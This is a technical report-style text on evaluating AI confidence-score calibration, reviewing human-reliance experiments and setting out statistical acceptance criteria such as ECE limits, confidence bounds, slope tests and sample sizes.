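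Calibration decision loss has the same estimation problem as the true calibration error when scores are continuous. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) that a perfectly calibrated system with scores spread between 1/3 and 2/3 has a measured loss of at least 1/9, however many cases the tester uses. Researchers have responded by weakening the guarantee in different ways.

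Rossellini and colleagues compare the operator only with alternatives that keep the order of the scores. They point out that nobody carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest surplus or shortfall of correct outputs over any continuous range of scores, divided by the number of cases. In the invented test, the four upper bins are 45 correct outputs short, so the error is 0.045. By reinterpreting the scores without changing their order, an operator could gain at most twice this error multiplied by the cost of a wrong output.

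Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full set of alternatives but change how the operator uses the score. Their soft-binned calibration decision loss assumes that the operator rounds each score to a grid before acting on it. The error in estimating this loss shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of cases, which is close to the best possible rate. But the guarantee is loose, because a value of 0.05 ensures only that an operator loses no more than 0.2 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

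All of these guarantees compare an operator who trusts the scores with one who uses the same scores differently or ignores them, so they don't cover information outside the score. For the smoke detector whose errors cancel between clear weather and fog, all of these measures are zero, even though operators in fog take a loss of 1.5 on alerts that they could have checked at a loss of 1.

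## What operators do when displayed confidence is wrong

The argument that passing the test justifies relying on the score starts with the premises that operators act on the displayed number (premise 1) and that they decide better when it matches how often the AI is correct (premise 2). In most experiments on these premises, participants see an AI's answer with its confidence score, often after answering the question themselves, and then make the final decision.

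### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

Researchers at the National University of Singapore ran the most direct test, in two online experiments with 126 participants each. Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each one showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people got 65.1% of the photographs right. The AI's answers and confidence scores came from a script, so the researchers held its accuracy at 70% and changed only its confidence. In each experiment, 42 participants saw an average score of 60%, 42 saw 70% and 42 saw 80%. Individual scores were up to 15 points above or below the average. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more. In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right.

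| Average displayed confidence | Switched to the AI's wrong answers | Did not switch to its right answers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (equal to accuracy) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The gain from the AI's help is the difference between participants' accuracy before and after they saw its answer. Confidence scores that were ten points too high led participants to rely on the AI too much, and they lost about 40% of this gain. Scores that were ten points too low led them to rely on it too little, and they lost about 45%.

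The high rates of under-reliance seem to include photographs on which the participant had already picked the right city and had no reason to switch. Participants working alone would have got about 35% of the photographs wrong. If they had switched to the right answer on only 27% of those, they would have gained at most 9.4 points, but the middle group gained 11.9.

Participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% to 29% of those with a miscalibrated AI answered correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options.

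In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round which kind of AI they had, and gave them the right answers during practice. About 75% of participants could then identify the miscalibration. Among those with the overconfident AI, over-reliance was lower than in the first experiment (32% vs. 41%), but under-reliance was higher (80% vs. 73%). Their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly different from the 7.2 points in the first experiment. With the underconfident AI, nothing changed significantly. Participants who knew that the scores were wrong also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

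The warning may have made participants overcorrect, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The two experiments also recruited participants separately, so differences in their results could partly reflect differences between the two groups.

In these experiments, a "well-calibrated" AI was one whose average score equalled its accuracy, which is only mean calibration, the weakest of the four levels described earlier. The results show that a large error in the average is harmful when people have no way to discover it, but they don't show what happens when the average is right and the slope is wrong.

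### How closely people follow the number

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use confidence scores to decide which answers to accept. They asked 272 online participants to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000. Each participant judged 40 profiles and learned after each one whether the judgement was right. One group worked alone, and four groups had help from an AI that was right on 80% of the profiles.

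| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after learning that its overall accuracy was 80% | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy did not help much, probably because it is the same for every profile, so people can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. Accuracy on similar people varies by profile, as a confidence score does. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

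The researchers had chosen the profiles so that four of the AI's eight errors had high confidence scores and four had low ones. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence accepted more of the high-scoring errors and fewer of the low-scoring ones than participants who saw only the answer. This is good evidence for premise 1, at least for the direction of the effect, and it also shows the harm a misleading score can do.

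*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports a similar pattern with words instead of percentages. In the study, 184 adults attempted 20 logic puzzles with help from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. When right answers had high confidence or wrong ones had low confidence, the AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it raised accuracy by only 2 points. With reversed labels, participants were much more likely to abandon their own correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, and to reject its right answers.

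Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated because, case by case, it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Such labels have perfect discrimination, which calibration does not require. The experiment therefore compares helpful labels with reversed ones, and it provides little evidence about scores that are a few points off. Every participant also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

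According to Fregosi and colleagues, participants in a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tended to trust an AI's answers when its confidence score was above 80% and to doubt them when it was below 60%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) write that showing the score in that experiment improved people's trust calibration but was not enough to improve joint human-AI decisions. One reason is that people can correct an AI's errors only if they know something the AI doesn't.

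Later papers describe a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin differently. Behzad and colleagues report that the model's confidence significantly affected people's willingness to follow it and their trust in it. Nizri and colleagues report that confidence had minimal impact on trust, and that the model's stated and observed accuracy mattered more. Both summaries could be accurate if the effect was real but small.

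In other experiments, scores made little difference. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared ways of supporting an AI's answer with extra information. They gave 100 science and engineering students ten visual puzzles in which a missing panel completes a pattern. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. They split the students into five groups of 20, one of which worked without AI.

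When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probability for each option rejected its answer and found the right one 37.5% of the time (30 of 80 cases). Students who saw a written explanation from a language model did so 16.2% of the time (13 of 80). Each of these two groups had 20 students, who each faced four AI errors. Differences in these rates across all four groups with AI help fell just short of significance (p = .055), and accuracy did not differ significantly either. The result justifies a larger study, but it is weak evidence that probabilities help people catch errors.

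The students also seem to have left much of the information in the probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues later calculated how well a simple rule would have done. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage because it reuses the students' own data.

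Probabilities did not help on verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group again had 20 students, and the AI again answered six questions out of ten correctly.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
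| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

A student who accepted every ChatGPT-5 answer would have scored 60%, so the students who saw the probabilities did worse than the AI alone. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. In the visual puzzles, a different model had spread its probabilities more widely. The confidence scores may therefore have failed because they were overconfident, or because written explanations suit verbal questions better. The experiment can't separate these reasons, since the task and the model changed together.

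*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI and found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

People also infer confidence from features other than the score. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made readers more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore misjudge how reliable a model's answers are even if its scores are calibrated. An ECE test would not detect this because it checks only the scores.

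An operator's confidence in their own answer also matters. In a smaller study of 27 students by Cohen and colleagues, those who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were surest. The screen showed no confidence score.

Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weak form. Higher scores usually make people more likely to accept an answer, but the effect varies greatly with the task, and explanations and people's own opinions also influence the decision. None of these experiments shows people applying the kind of fixed threshold assumed in the argument for reliance, such as accepting everything above 85%.

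### Learning to correct for wrong scores

In the first Singapore experiment, participants could not find out that the scores were wrong. An operator who sends crews to smoke alerts soon learns which were fires, and might adjust. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can adjust in this way. They showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then saw the correct answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

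The AI was right half the time in every condition. In the standard condition, scores above 50% usually meant a right answer. The best cutoff for separating right answers from wrong ones was about 75% in the overconfident condition and about 25% in the underconfident condition. In the reversed condition, low scores meant the AI was probably right.

| Condition | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
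|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants with overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as those with standard scores. Participants with the overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right, but this fell to 19%. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of participants who saw them failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. People seem to correct easily for scores that are too high or too low, but find it hard to give up the idea that a higher score is better.

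These results are evidence against premise 2, because people given the wrong scores eventually decided as well as anyone else. However, the task made learning unusually easy. In the standard condition, the log odds of the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Before rounding, the log odds that an answer was right were therefore eight times the log odds of its score. An answer with a score of 60% was right about 96% of the time in this condition, but less than 1% of the time with the overconfident AI.

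Even the standard scores were far from calibrated, with a slope of 8. More importantly, right and wrong answers had such different scores that a perfect learner could have used the scores to judge 97% of the answers correctly. Scores from real systems are much weaker clues to whether an answer is right. In the invented test from earlier sections, outputs with a score of 95% were correct 88% of the time. An operator who recorded every outcome would need about 80 such outputs to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

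Some operators also wait a long time for feedback. A loan officer may not know for years whether a borrower will repay, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) presents a different kind of contrary evidence. It used the reliability part of the Brier score to measure the gap between people's confidence in their own judgements and their accuracy. In the group given the AI's original scores, this error fell from 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the third, which is equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from 25 percentage points to 20. In the group given recalibrated scores, it went from 0.062 to 0.068, a change that could easily be due to chance.

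If this result holds up, recalibrating an AI's scores can make it harder for people to judge themselves. But operators who judge themselves better do not necessarily make better decisions about the AI's outputs, so the finding bears only indirectly on premise 2.

### The case for deliberately uncalibrated scores

Some researchers argue that designers should sometimes display scores they know to be wrong, because operators act on the confidence they perceive. If operators treat a displayed 90% as if it were 80%, a designer who wants them to act on 80% should display 90%.

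Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou published the best-known evidence in 2022. As Nizri and colleagues describe it, presenting an AI as more confident than it was made people's final decisions more accurate and made people more confident in them. The result held across several tasks, and simulations supported it. A plausible explanation is that people who give too little weight to good advice benefit from being encouraged to follow it.

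Nizri and colleagues tested a specific correction based on prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The perceived weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.71 for Americans, according to an earlier international survey. With this value, a displayed 85% feels like 73%. With the earlier costs of 2 for a check and 10 for a wrong output, an operator should accept outputs above 80%. An operator who sees a correct 85% will check the output at a cost of 2, although accepting it would cost 1.5 on average. A display of about 94% would feel like 85% and lead to the better decision.

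Paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, did the experiment's two tasks. In one, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain for each of 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Participants saw the real outcome after each decision. Each person saw one of five versions of the scores, including the original scores, recalibrated scores, and recalibrated scores with the prospect theory correction.

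Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, so both systems would have failed a limit of 0.05 before recalibration and passed easily afterwards. Yet recalibration did not significantly change people's trust, and the correlation between the scores and people's decisions rose only marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. Adding the correction increased that correlation significantly in both tasks, although the corrected scores were no longer calibrated. The researchers' formula displays a calibrated 70% as about 85% and a calibrated 20% as about 13%.

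Correlation is a poor measure of whether people decide well, so this result weakens premise 2 less than it seems to. If every score rose by ten points and people cancelled correspondingly more picnics, the correlation would stay the same. It therefore can't detect the over-reliance and under-reliance that the Singapore researchers found. A higher correlation shows that people followed the scores more closely, which is good only if the scores are reliable. Nizri and colleagues don't report whether people's decisions turned out better.

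A designer who wants to correct for people's perceptions also has to know what those perceptions are. Li and Steyvers estimated how participants interpreted the scores before receiving any feedback, and their estimates differ from what prospect theory predicts. The table compares the formula for w(p) with the average values they estimated.

| Displayed score | Perceived, by prospect theory | Perceived, by Li and Steyvers' estimates |
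|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 46% | 65% |
| 70% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% |

A designer should raise a displayed score of 90% if people give it too little weight, as prospect theory holds. But raising it would create overconfidence if people take 90% almost at face value, as in the other estimates. The difference may come from the tasks or the participants. Li and Steyvers also found large differences between individuals, so a correction that suits the average operator could mislead many others.

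Inflated scores might also stop working if operators get feedback. Operators can learn that this system is right 85% of the time when it shows "94%", as Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount overconfident scores. The inflation could then do harm if a new operator takes over or a software update removes it.

Fregosi and colleagues worry about the transparency of distorted scores, and about over-reliance on them in critical settings where a person remains accountable. When vendors choose the distortion, a buyer can't tell from the screen whether the vendor inflated the scores to improve decisions or to make the product look better. Calibrated scores at least have a meaning that an outsider can check.

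Premise 2 is strongest where operators take the scores roughly at face value and can't learn from outcomes, as in the first Singapore experiment. It is weaker where they get fast feedback, and it can fail where they consistently give good advice too little weight. Even in that last case, the evidence supports distorting scores only for a task and a group of people the designer has studied.

### Why the experiments don't support a numerical limit

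A buyer who sets an ECE limit of 0.05 would want evidence that operators make good decisions when ECE is below the limit and noticeably worse ones when it is above. None of the experiments described here varied the size of the miscalibration finely enough to provide that evidence.

| Study | Participants | Errors in the displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore experiments | 252 online volunteers | Average score 10 points too low, correct, or 10 points too high |
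| Behzad and colleagues | 272 online volunteers | High scores on half of the AI's errors |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 184 adults | Labels that pointed the right or wrong way |
| Cohen and colleagues | 207 science and engineering students | No deliberate variation |
| Li and Steyvers | 200 online volunteers | Large shifts up or down, or reversed scores |
| Nizri and colleagues | 325 paid online workers | ECE of 0.089 or 0.008 for rain, 0.064 or 0.006 for loans, plus deliberate distortion |

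The Singapore experiments come closest to measuring the harm from a calibration error of known size. Since binned ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall accuracy, both miscalibrated versions had an ECE of at least 0.10. The results suggest that an ECE of 0.10 is too high for that task if the errors all go in one direction, but they don't show whether 0.05 would be acceptable.

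If the harm from overconfidence grows in proportion to its size, which is a guess, scores that are five points too high would reduce the gain in accuracy by about 2.4 points. In the second experiment, gains varied between participants with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference would require about 170 people in each group. The Singapore study had 42 in each group, and the smallest difference it could detect as reliably was about 4.7 points, the entire effect of a ten-point error.

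Nizri and colleagues had Platt-scaled scores with intermediate errors (an ECE of 0.038 for rain and 0.025 for loans), but they showed participants only the most accurate recalibration. Also showing the Platt-scaled scores would have produced the beginnings of a curve, though a rough one with 30 to 35 people in each group.

The harm from miscalibration may not grow smoothly with the size of the error. If people trust scores above 80% and doubt those below 60%, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a three-point error matters mainly when it moves a score across one of those thresholds. Two systems with the same ECE could then have very different effects on the same operator. An experiment to support an acceptance limit would have to vary both where the errors fall and how large they are.

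It would also need trained operators of the system being tested, with more than a modest payment at stake. No study in the table met either condition. Research with professionals is mostly about whether and how to show confidence. In 2006, for example, McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots who used a decision aid for icing. Behzad and colleagues cite that study to support the view that showing uncertainty in forms other than probabilities can improve trust calibration. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help with confidence information led to more accurate diagnoses than AI help without it. These studies support showing confidence to professionals, but they don't show how much error in that confidence professionals can tolerate.

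Trained operators could be more or less vulnerable to wrong scores than volunteers. Months of work with one system give them far more feedback than volunteers get from 50 trials with coloured dots. They may also have information about a case that the system lacks, although even perfectly calibrated scores can make that information hard to use. But training can also teach operators to trust a system too much, as it did with the Patriot crews in 2003. A buyer who needs a limit for professional operators would therefore have to test it on those operators, with feedback at the speed they get it at work.

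## How to write a calibration acceptance criterion

The experiments on operators don't supply a limit, so a buyer has to find one elsewhere. A requirement such as "ECE no greater than 0.05" is incomplete unless it also states what the tester counts, on which cases, and how strong the evidence has to be.

### What the requirement must fix

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) covers forecasts of continuous quantities, such as a robot's position. Before checking these forecasts, a team has to decide what form the predictions take, how to measure miscalibration, how much of it is acceptable, and when to test. For confidence scores, the requirement has to specify the event that counts as correct, the population, the score, the estimator and its bins, the limit, the rule for uncertainty, and the subgroups.

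The buyer must define the event precisely enough for someone to label cases. For example, a controlled burn produces real smoke, but sending a crew to it wastes a trip, so the buyer must say whether such an alert is correct. The requirement also needs a rule for cases that nobody can settle. If 30 of the 242 wrong outputs in the invented test were unsettled cases, leaving them out would raise the accuracy from 75.8% to 78.1%. That change of 2.3 points is nearly half as large as a limit of five points.

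Medical researchers have a checklist for judging how a study defined and determined its outcomes. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) ask whether the researchers fixed the definition of the outcome beforehand, applied it to every patient in the same way, and determined the outcome without knowing the information the model used. For an AI system, the last question means that whoever labels a case should not see the system's answer or its score.

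Test cases should come from the population and setting in which people will use the system. According to Riley and colleagues, most studies instead use data that were already available or easy to collect. UK Biobank, a large British health database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it leaves the model's performance for people of other ages uncertain. A buyer can avoid this by drawing cases at random from its own recent work.

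The score should be the number the operator sees, after any rounding, in the software version being offered. The requirement also needs to state the formula, the bin edges, and how to treat outputs without a score and scores of exactly 100%, since any of these can determine whether a system passes.

Finally, before the test, the buyer should name the subgroups and set a limit for each, so that nobody can pick the ones with good results afterwards. The limit and the rule for uncertainty take more work to set.

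### Three rules for passing

Testers use three rules to decide whether a result meets a calibration requirement.

- **Point-estimate rule:** the system passes if its measured ECE is below the limit.
- **Upper-bound rule:** the system passes if a 95% upper confidence bound on its ECE is below the limit.
- **Non-rejection rule:** the system passes if a statistical test fails to reject the hypothesis that it is perfectly calibrated.

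An upper bound for binned ECE is easy to compute. The tester records score minus outcome for each case in an overconfident bin and outcome minus score for each case in an underconfident bin. The average of these values is the ECE. In the invented test, their standard deviation is about 0.42, so with 1,000 cases the standard error is 0.42/√1,000 = 0.013, and the bound is 0.048 + 1.645 × 0.013, or about 0.070. If chance has reversed the direction of the gap in some bin, the measured ECE is too high, so the bound remains conservative. The bound does not account for errors that cancel within a bin.

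The non-rejection rule usually uses the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. For each bin, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers of correct outputs and divides by n × s × (1 − s), where n is the number of cases in the bin and s is their mean score. The tester then adds the results across bins. With five bins and new cases, a sum above 11.1 counts as rejection, because a perfectly calibrated system exceeds that value in only about 5% of tests.

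The table applies the three rules to tests of different sizes, all with the same accuracy in each bin as the invented test (ignoring fractions of a case). The limit on ECE is 0.05.

| Test cases | ECE | Upper bound | Hosmer–Lemeshow sum | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule | Non-rejection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.116 | 3.9 | pass | fail | pass |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 38.9 | pass | fail | fail |
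| 200,000 | 0.048 | 0.0495 | 7,789 | pass | pass | fail |

Under the non-rejection rule, the system passes only the smallest test. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy stay the same, the Hosmer–Lemeshow sum grows in proportion to the number of cases, so a vendor with a miscalibrated system has the best chance of passing if it tests as few cases as possible. If the accuracies in the invented test were the true frequencies, the system would pass about 60% of the time with 100 cases and almost never with 1,000.

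The upper-bound rule reverses that incentive because the margin it adds to the ECE shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. Small tests are therefore harder to pass, and a vendor with a good system has a reason to pay for a large one. A perfectly calibrated system with the same scores would almost never pass with 100 cases, but would pass about nine times in ten with 1,000.

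The point-estimate rule does not account for chance. Binned ECE is biased upward, so the rule fails too many good systems in small tests. In a large test, a system whose true error is exactly at the limit passes about half the time.

Researchers still use the non-rejection rule. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, accepts calibration as good whenever the Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value is above 0.05. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated and warn against interpreting a non-significant result this way, especially in small samples.

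Machine learning has a similar test, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, describes for any calibration measure. The tester keeps the scores, draws new outcomes at random as if the scores were right, and recomputes the measure many times. If the real result is not unusually high compared with these, the tester accepts that the scores are calibrated, though the survey adds that this means only a lack of evidence against calibration. Chatterjee and Barber's two tests based on rankECE also start from the hypothesis of perfect calibration. Such tests are useful for detecting miscalibration, but failing to detect it is a poor reason to approve a system.

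The same rule can also be written with a confidence interval. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for the squared-gap version of ECE. They suggest that if the interval includes zero, a provider can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data. But small tests give wide intervals, which easily include zero, so a buyer should look at the upper end instead.

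The contract should also specify how to compute the interval. Sun and colleagues found that the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases to estimate chance variation, produces intervals that miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small.

When the test sample is very large, good systems fail the non-rejection rule. Lane points out that real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly, so a big enough sample always leads to rejection. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, describe the same problem with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which becomes more likely to reject a model over a practically irrelevant discrepancy as the sample grows.

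The remedy is to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the system is miscalibrated by more than some margin, and to pass the system only if the data reject that hypothesis. Biostatisticians call this equivalence testing. The upper-bound rule does this for ECE. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) does it for the whole calibration curve. Its method gives a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence, assuming the true frequency never falls as the score rises. A system passes if the band stays within the margin on either side of the diagonal.

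Dimitriadis and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts low birth weight. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejected the model, but their calibration band contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow at the small probabilities that matter most for this use. The drawback is that they need at least 5,000 cases for reasonably narrow bands. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the reversed test to a broader family of predictions.

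Adding a tolerance does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Valentin lets forecast intervals contain the outcome slightly less often than they should, typically by 1 to 5 percentage points, and rejects a system only if the data show a larger shortfall. The test also adds an allowance for chance, which is 12.2 points with 100 cases. With a 5-point tolerance, intervals that should contain the outcome 90% of the time can therefore pass when only 73% of them do. With 365 cases, they can pass at 79%. A buyer who wants proof of calibration should count the allowance for chance against the system.

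The requirement should limit the number of attempts, whatever rule it uses. Under the upper-bound rule, a system whose true error is exactly at the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing. If that chance is 5% and the vendor can try five times, each time on fresh cases, the chance of at least one pass is 23%.

### A limit derived from costs

Suppose accepting a wrong output costs L and checking an output costs 0.1L. Accepting without a check is then right only when the chance that the output is correct is above 0.9. In the top bin of the invented test, the score is 0.95 but the accuracy is 0.88. An operator who trusts the scores accepts these outputs unchecked, at an average cost of 0.12L each, when checking them would cost 0.10L each. The extra cost is 0.02L per output, or 6L over the bin's 300 outputs.

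The system is also overconfident by five points at scores of 0.75 and 0.85. These two bins make up almost half of its ECE, but the overconfidence there doesn't change which outputs the operator needs to check. Outputs with a score of 0.85 are correct 80% of the time, and the operator would still need to check them if they were correct 85% of the time.

The next table shows the same seven-point gap at three scores and two checking costs. When a check costs 0.3L, the acceptance threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

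| Score | Accuracy | Loss per output, check costs 0.1L | Loss per output, check costs 0.3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.02L |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.02L | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A gap between score and accuracy does harm only if the two lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If three systems each gave all their outputs one of these scores, they would have the same ECE of 0.07, but which of them did harm would depend on the buyer's threshold. No single ECE limit can therefore suit every use.

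An ECE limit can still cap the extra loss per output at the true calibration error times L. A buyer willing to lose 0.01L per output could demand an error of at most 0.01, but that is usually much stricter than necessary. In the invented test, the loss averages 0.006L over all 1,000 outputs, an eighth of the cap.

The buyer can also set a more direct requirement for the accuracy of the outputs that operators will accept. If the threshold is t, accepting a group of outputs with a lower accuracy q loses (t − q)L per output. The buyer can therefore require that outputs displayed at 90% or more be correct at least 90% of the time, and demand a lower confidence bound of at least 90% as proof. In the invented test, these outputs have an accuracy of 0.88 and a lower bound of about 0.85, so the system fails.

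This requirement also needs only a small sample to test. If the true accuracy of the accepted outputs were 95%, the vendor would need to check about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is above 90%.

An average over all accepted outputs can hide errors just above the threshold, where a small gap between confidence and accuracy is enough to reverse the right decision. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) advise in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that a test should, at minimum, give a precise calibration curve around the probabilities at which doctors might change their decision. A buyer can similarly test the outputs scored between 90% and 95% separately.

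Buyers seldom know their costs exactly, but they can test a system over a range of thresholds, as Van Calster and colleagues did for the ovarian tumour model. They explain that a 10% threshold for advanced surgery implies that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of operating unnecessarily on a benign one. Their consultations with clinicians in different countries gave a range of reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%. They then checked, across that whole range, whether decisions based on the model were better than treating every patient alike. At a check cost of 0.1L, the invented system fails this test too, because checking everything costs less than trusting its scores.

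### Limits on the slope and intercept

A requirement at one threshold protects operators who use that threshold. Limits on the slope and intercept cover more of the scale, which is useful if operators who weigh errors differently share a system.

A criterion might require a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, which is fairly lenient. If the calibration curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5, a slope of 0.8 means that outputs scored 0.95 are correct 91% of the time and outputs scored 0.90 are correct 85% of the time. With a slope of 1.2, the figures are 97% and 93%. At a threshold of 0.9, the operator of a system with a slope of 0.8 could lose almost 0.05L on each output scored 0.90.

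The invented test still fails. Its slope is 0.63, and the whole interval, from 0.46 to 0.79, is below the range.

The slope alone can miss scores that are all too high, so the intercept needs a limit too. A range of −0.2 to 0.2 would keep the average odds of a correct output between 18% below and 22% above what the scores imply. The invented test's intercept of −0.28 is outside this range.

As with the upper-bound rule, the whole 95% interval must fall within the range, not only the estimate. *Development and external validation of an admission risk prediction model*, a study of patients who had left early psychosis services, reports a slope of 0.86 on new patients, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.05. If a buyer required a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, the model would pass on the estimate but fail on the interval. The researchers then recalibrated the model with the slope and intercept they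 had just measured, which made the slope exactly 1. Even then the interval ran from 0.78 to 1.22, slightly wider than the range, so no model with that much uncertainty could have passed.

### How many cases the test needs

In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) checked the usual minimum of 100 patients with the event and 100 without it by simulating tests of models whose true calibration they knew. For confidence scores, the two groups correspond to correct and incorrect outputs. For a model that diagnoses deep-vein thrombosis, intervals for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46 in tests with about 100 events and 0.33 in tests with about 200.

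Snell and colleagues needed 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had a thrombosis, to narrow the interval to a width of 0.2, for example from 0.9 to 1.1. A reasonably precise estimate of discrimination required only 385 patients. They conclude that precise estimates of calibration often require more than 200 events and 200 non-events.

The number of events needed also depends on how widely the scores are spread, because the slope is harder to estimate from a narrow range of scores. When the log odds of the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

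Riley and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases. Let x be the log odds of a case's score, p its expected chance of being correct, and w = p(1 − p). If A is the average of w over all cases, B the average of wx and C the average of wx², then

N = A / (SE² × (AC − B²)),

where SE is the target standard error of the slope. For a 95% interval of ±0.1, SE is 0.1/1.96, or 0.051. With the scores and accuracies of the invented test, A is 0.173, B is 0.235 and C is 0.460, so the test would need about 2,750 cases. The actual test had 1,000, and its interval was about ±0.17.

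A perfectly calibrated system with the same scores would need more cases, about 4,300, because its accuracy at high scores would be closer to 1 and those cases would contain less information about the slope. The thrombosis model likewise needs 2,430 patients if the true slope is 1 and 1,900 if it is 0.8. A tester who plans for a slope of 1 should therefore have enough cases if the true slope is lower.

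A narrower interval can require a much larger test. For a model that predicts whether patients with covid-19 will deteriorate in hospital, Riley and colleagues calculate that an interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients and one 0.2 wide requires 2,137. They doubt that the larger test would be worthwhile, because the calibration curves in their simulations became only slightly more stable.

Planning for a pass also means allowing for chance variation in the slope estimate. With 3,000 cases and the scores of the invented test, a perfectly calibrated system would have a slope interval of about ±0.12. It would pass, with the whole interval between 0.8 and 1.2, about 80% of the time. A system with a true slope of 0.9 would pass only about 40% of the time, even though 0.9 is within the range.

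The upper-bound rule for ECE needs a similar number of cases. With a limit of 0.05, a system that is overconfident by three percentage points at every score needs between 2,500 and 3,000 cases for an 80% chance of passing. One that is overconfident by four points needs about 10,000.

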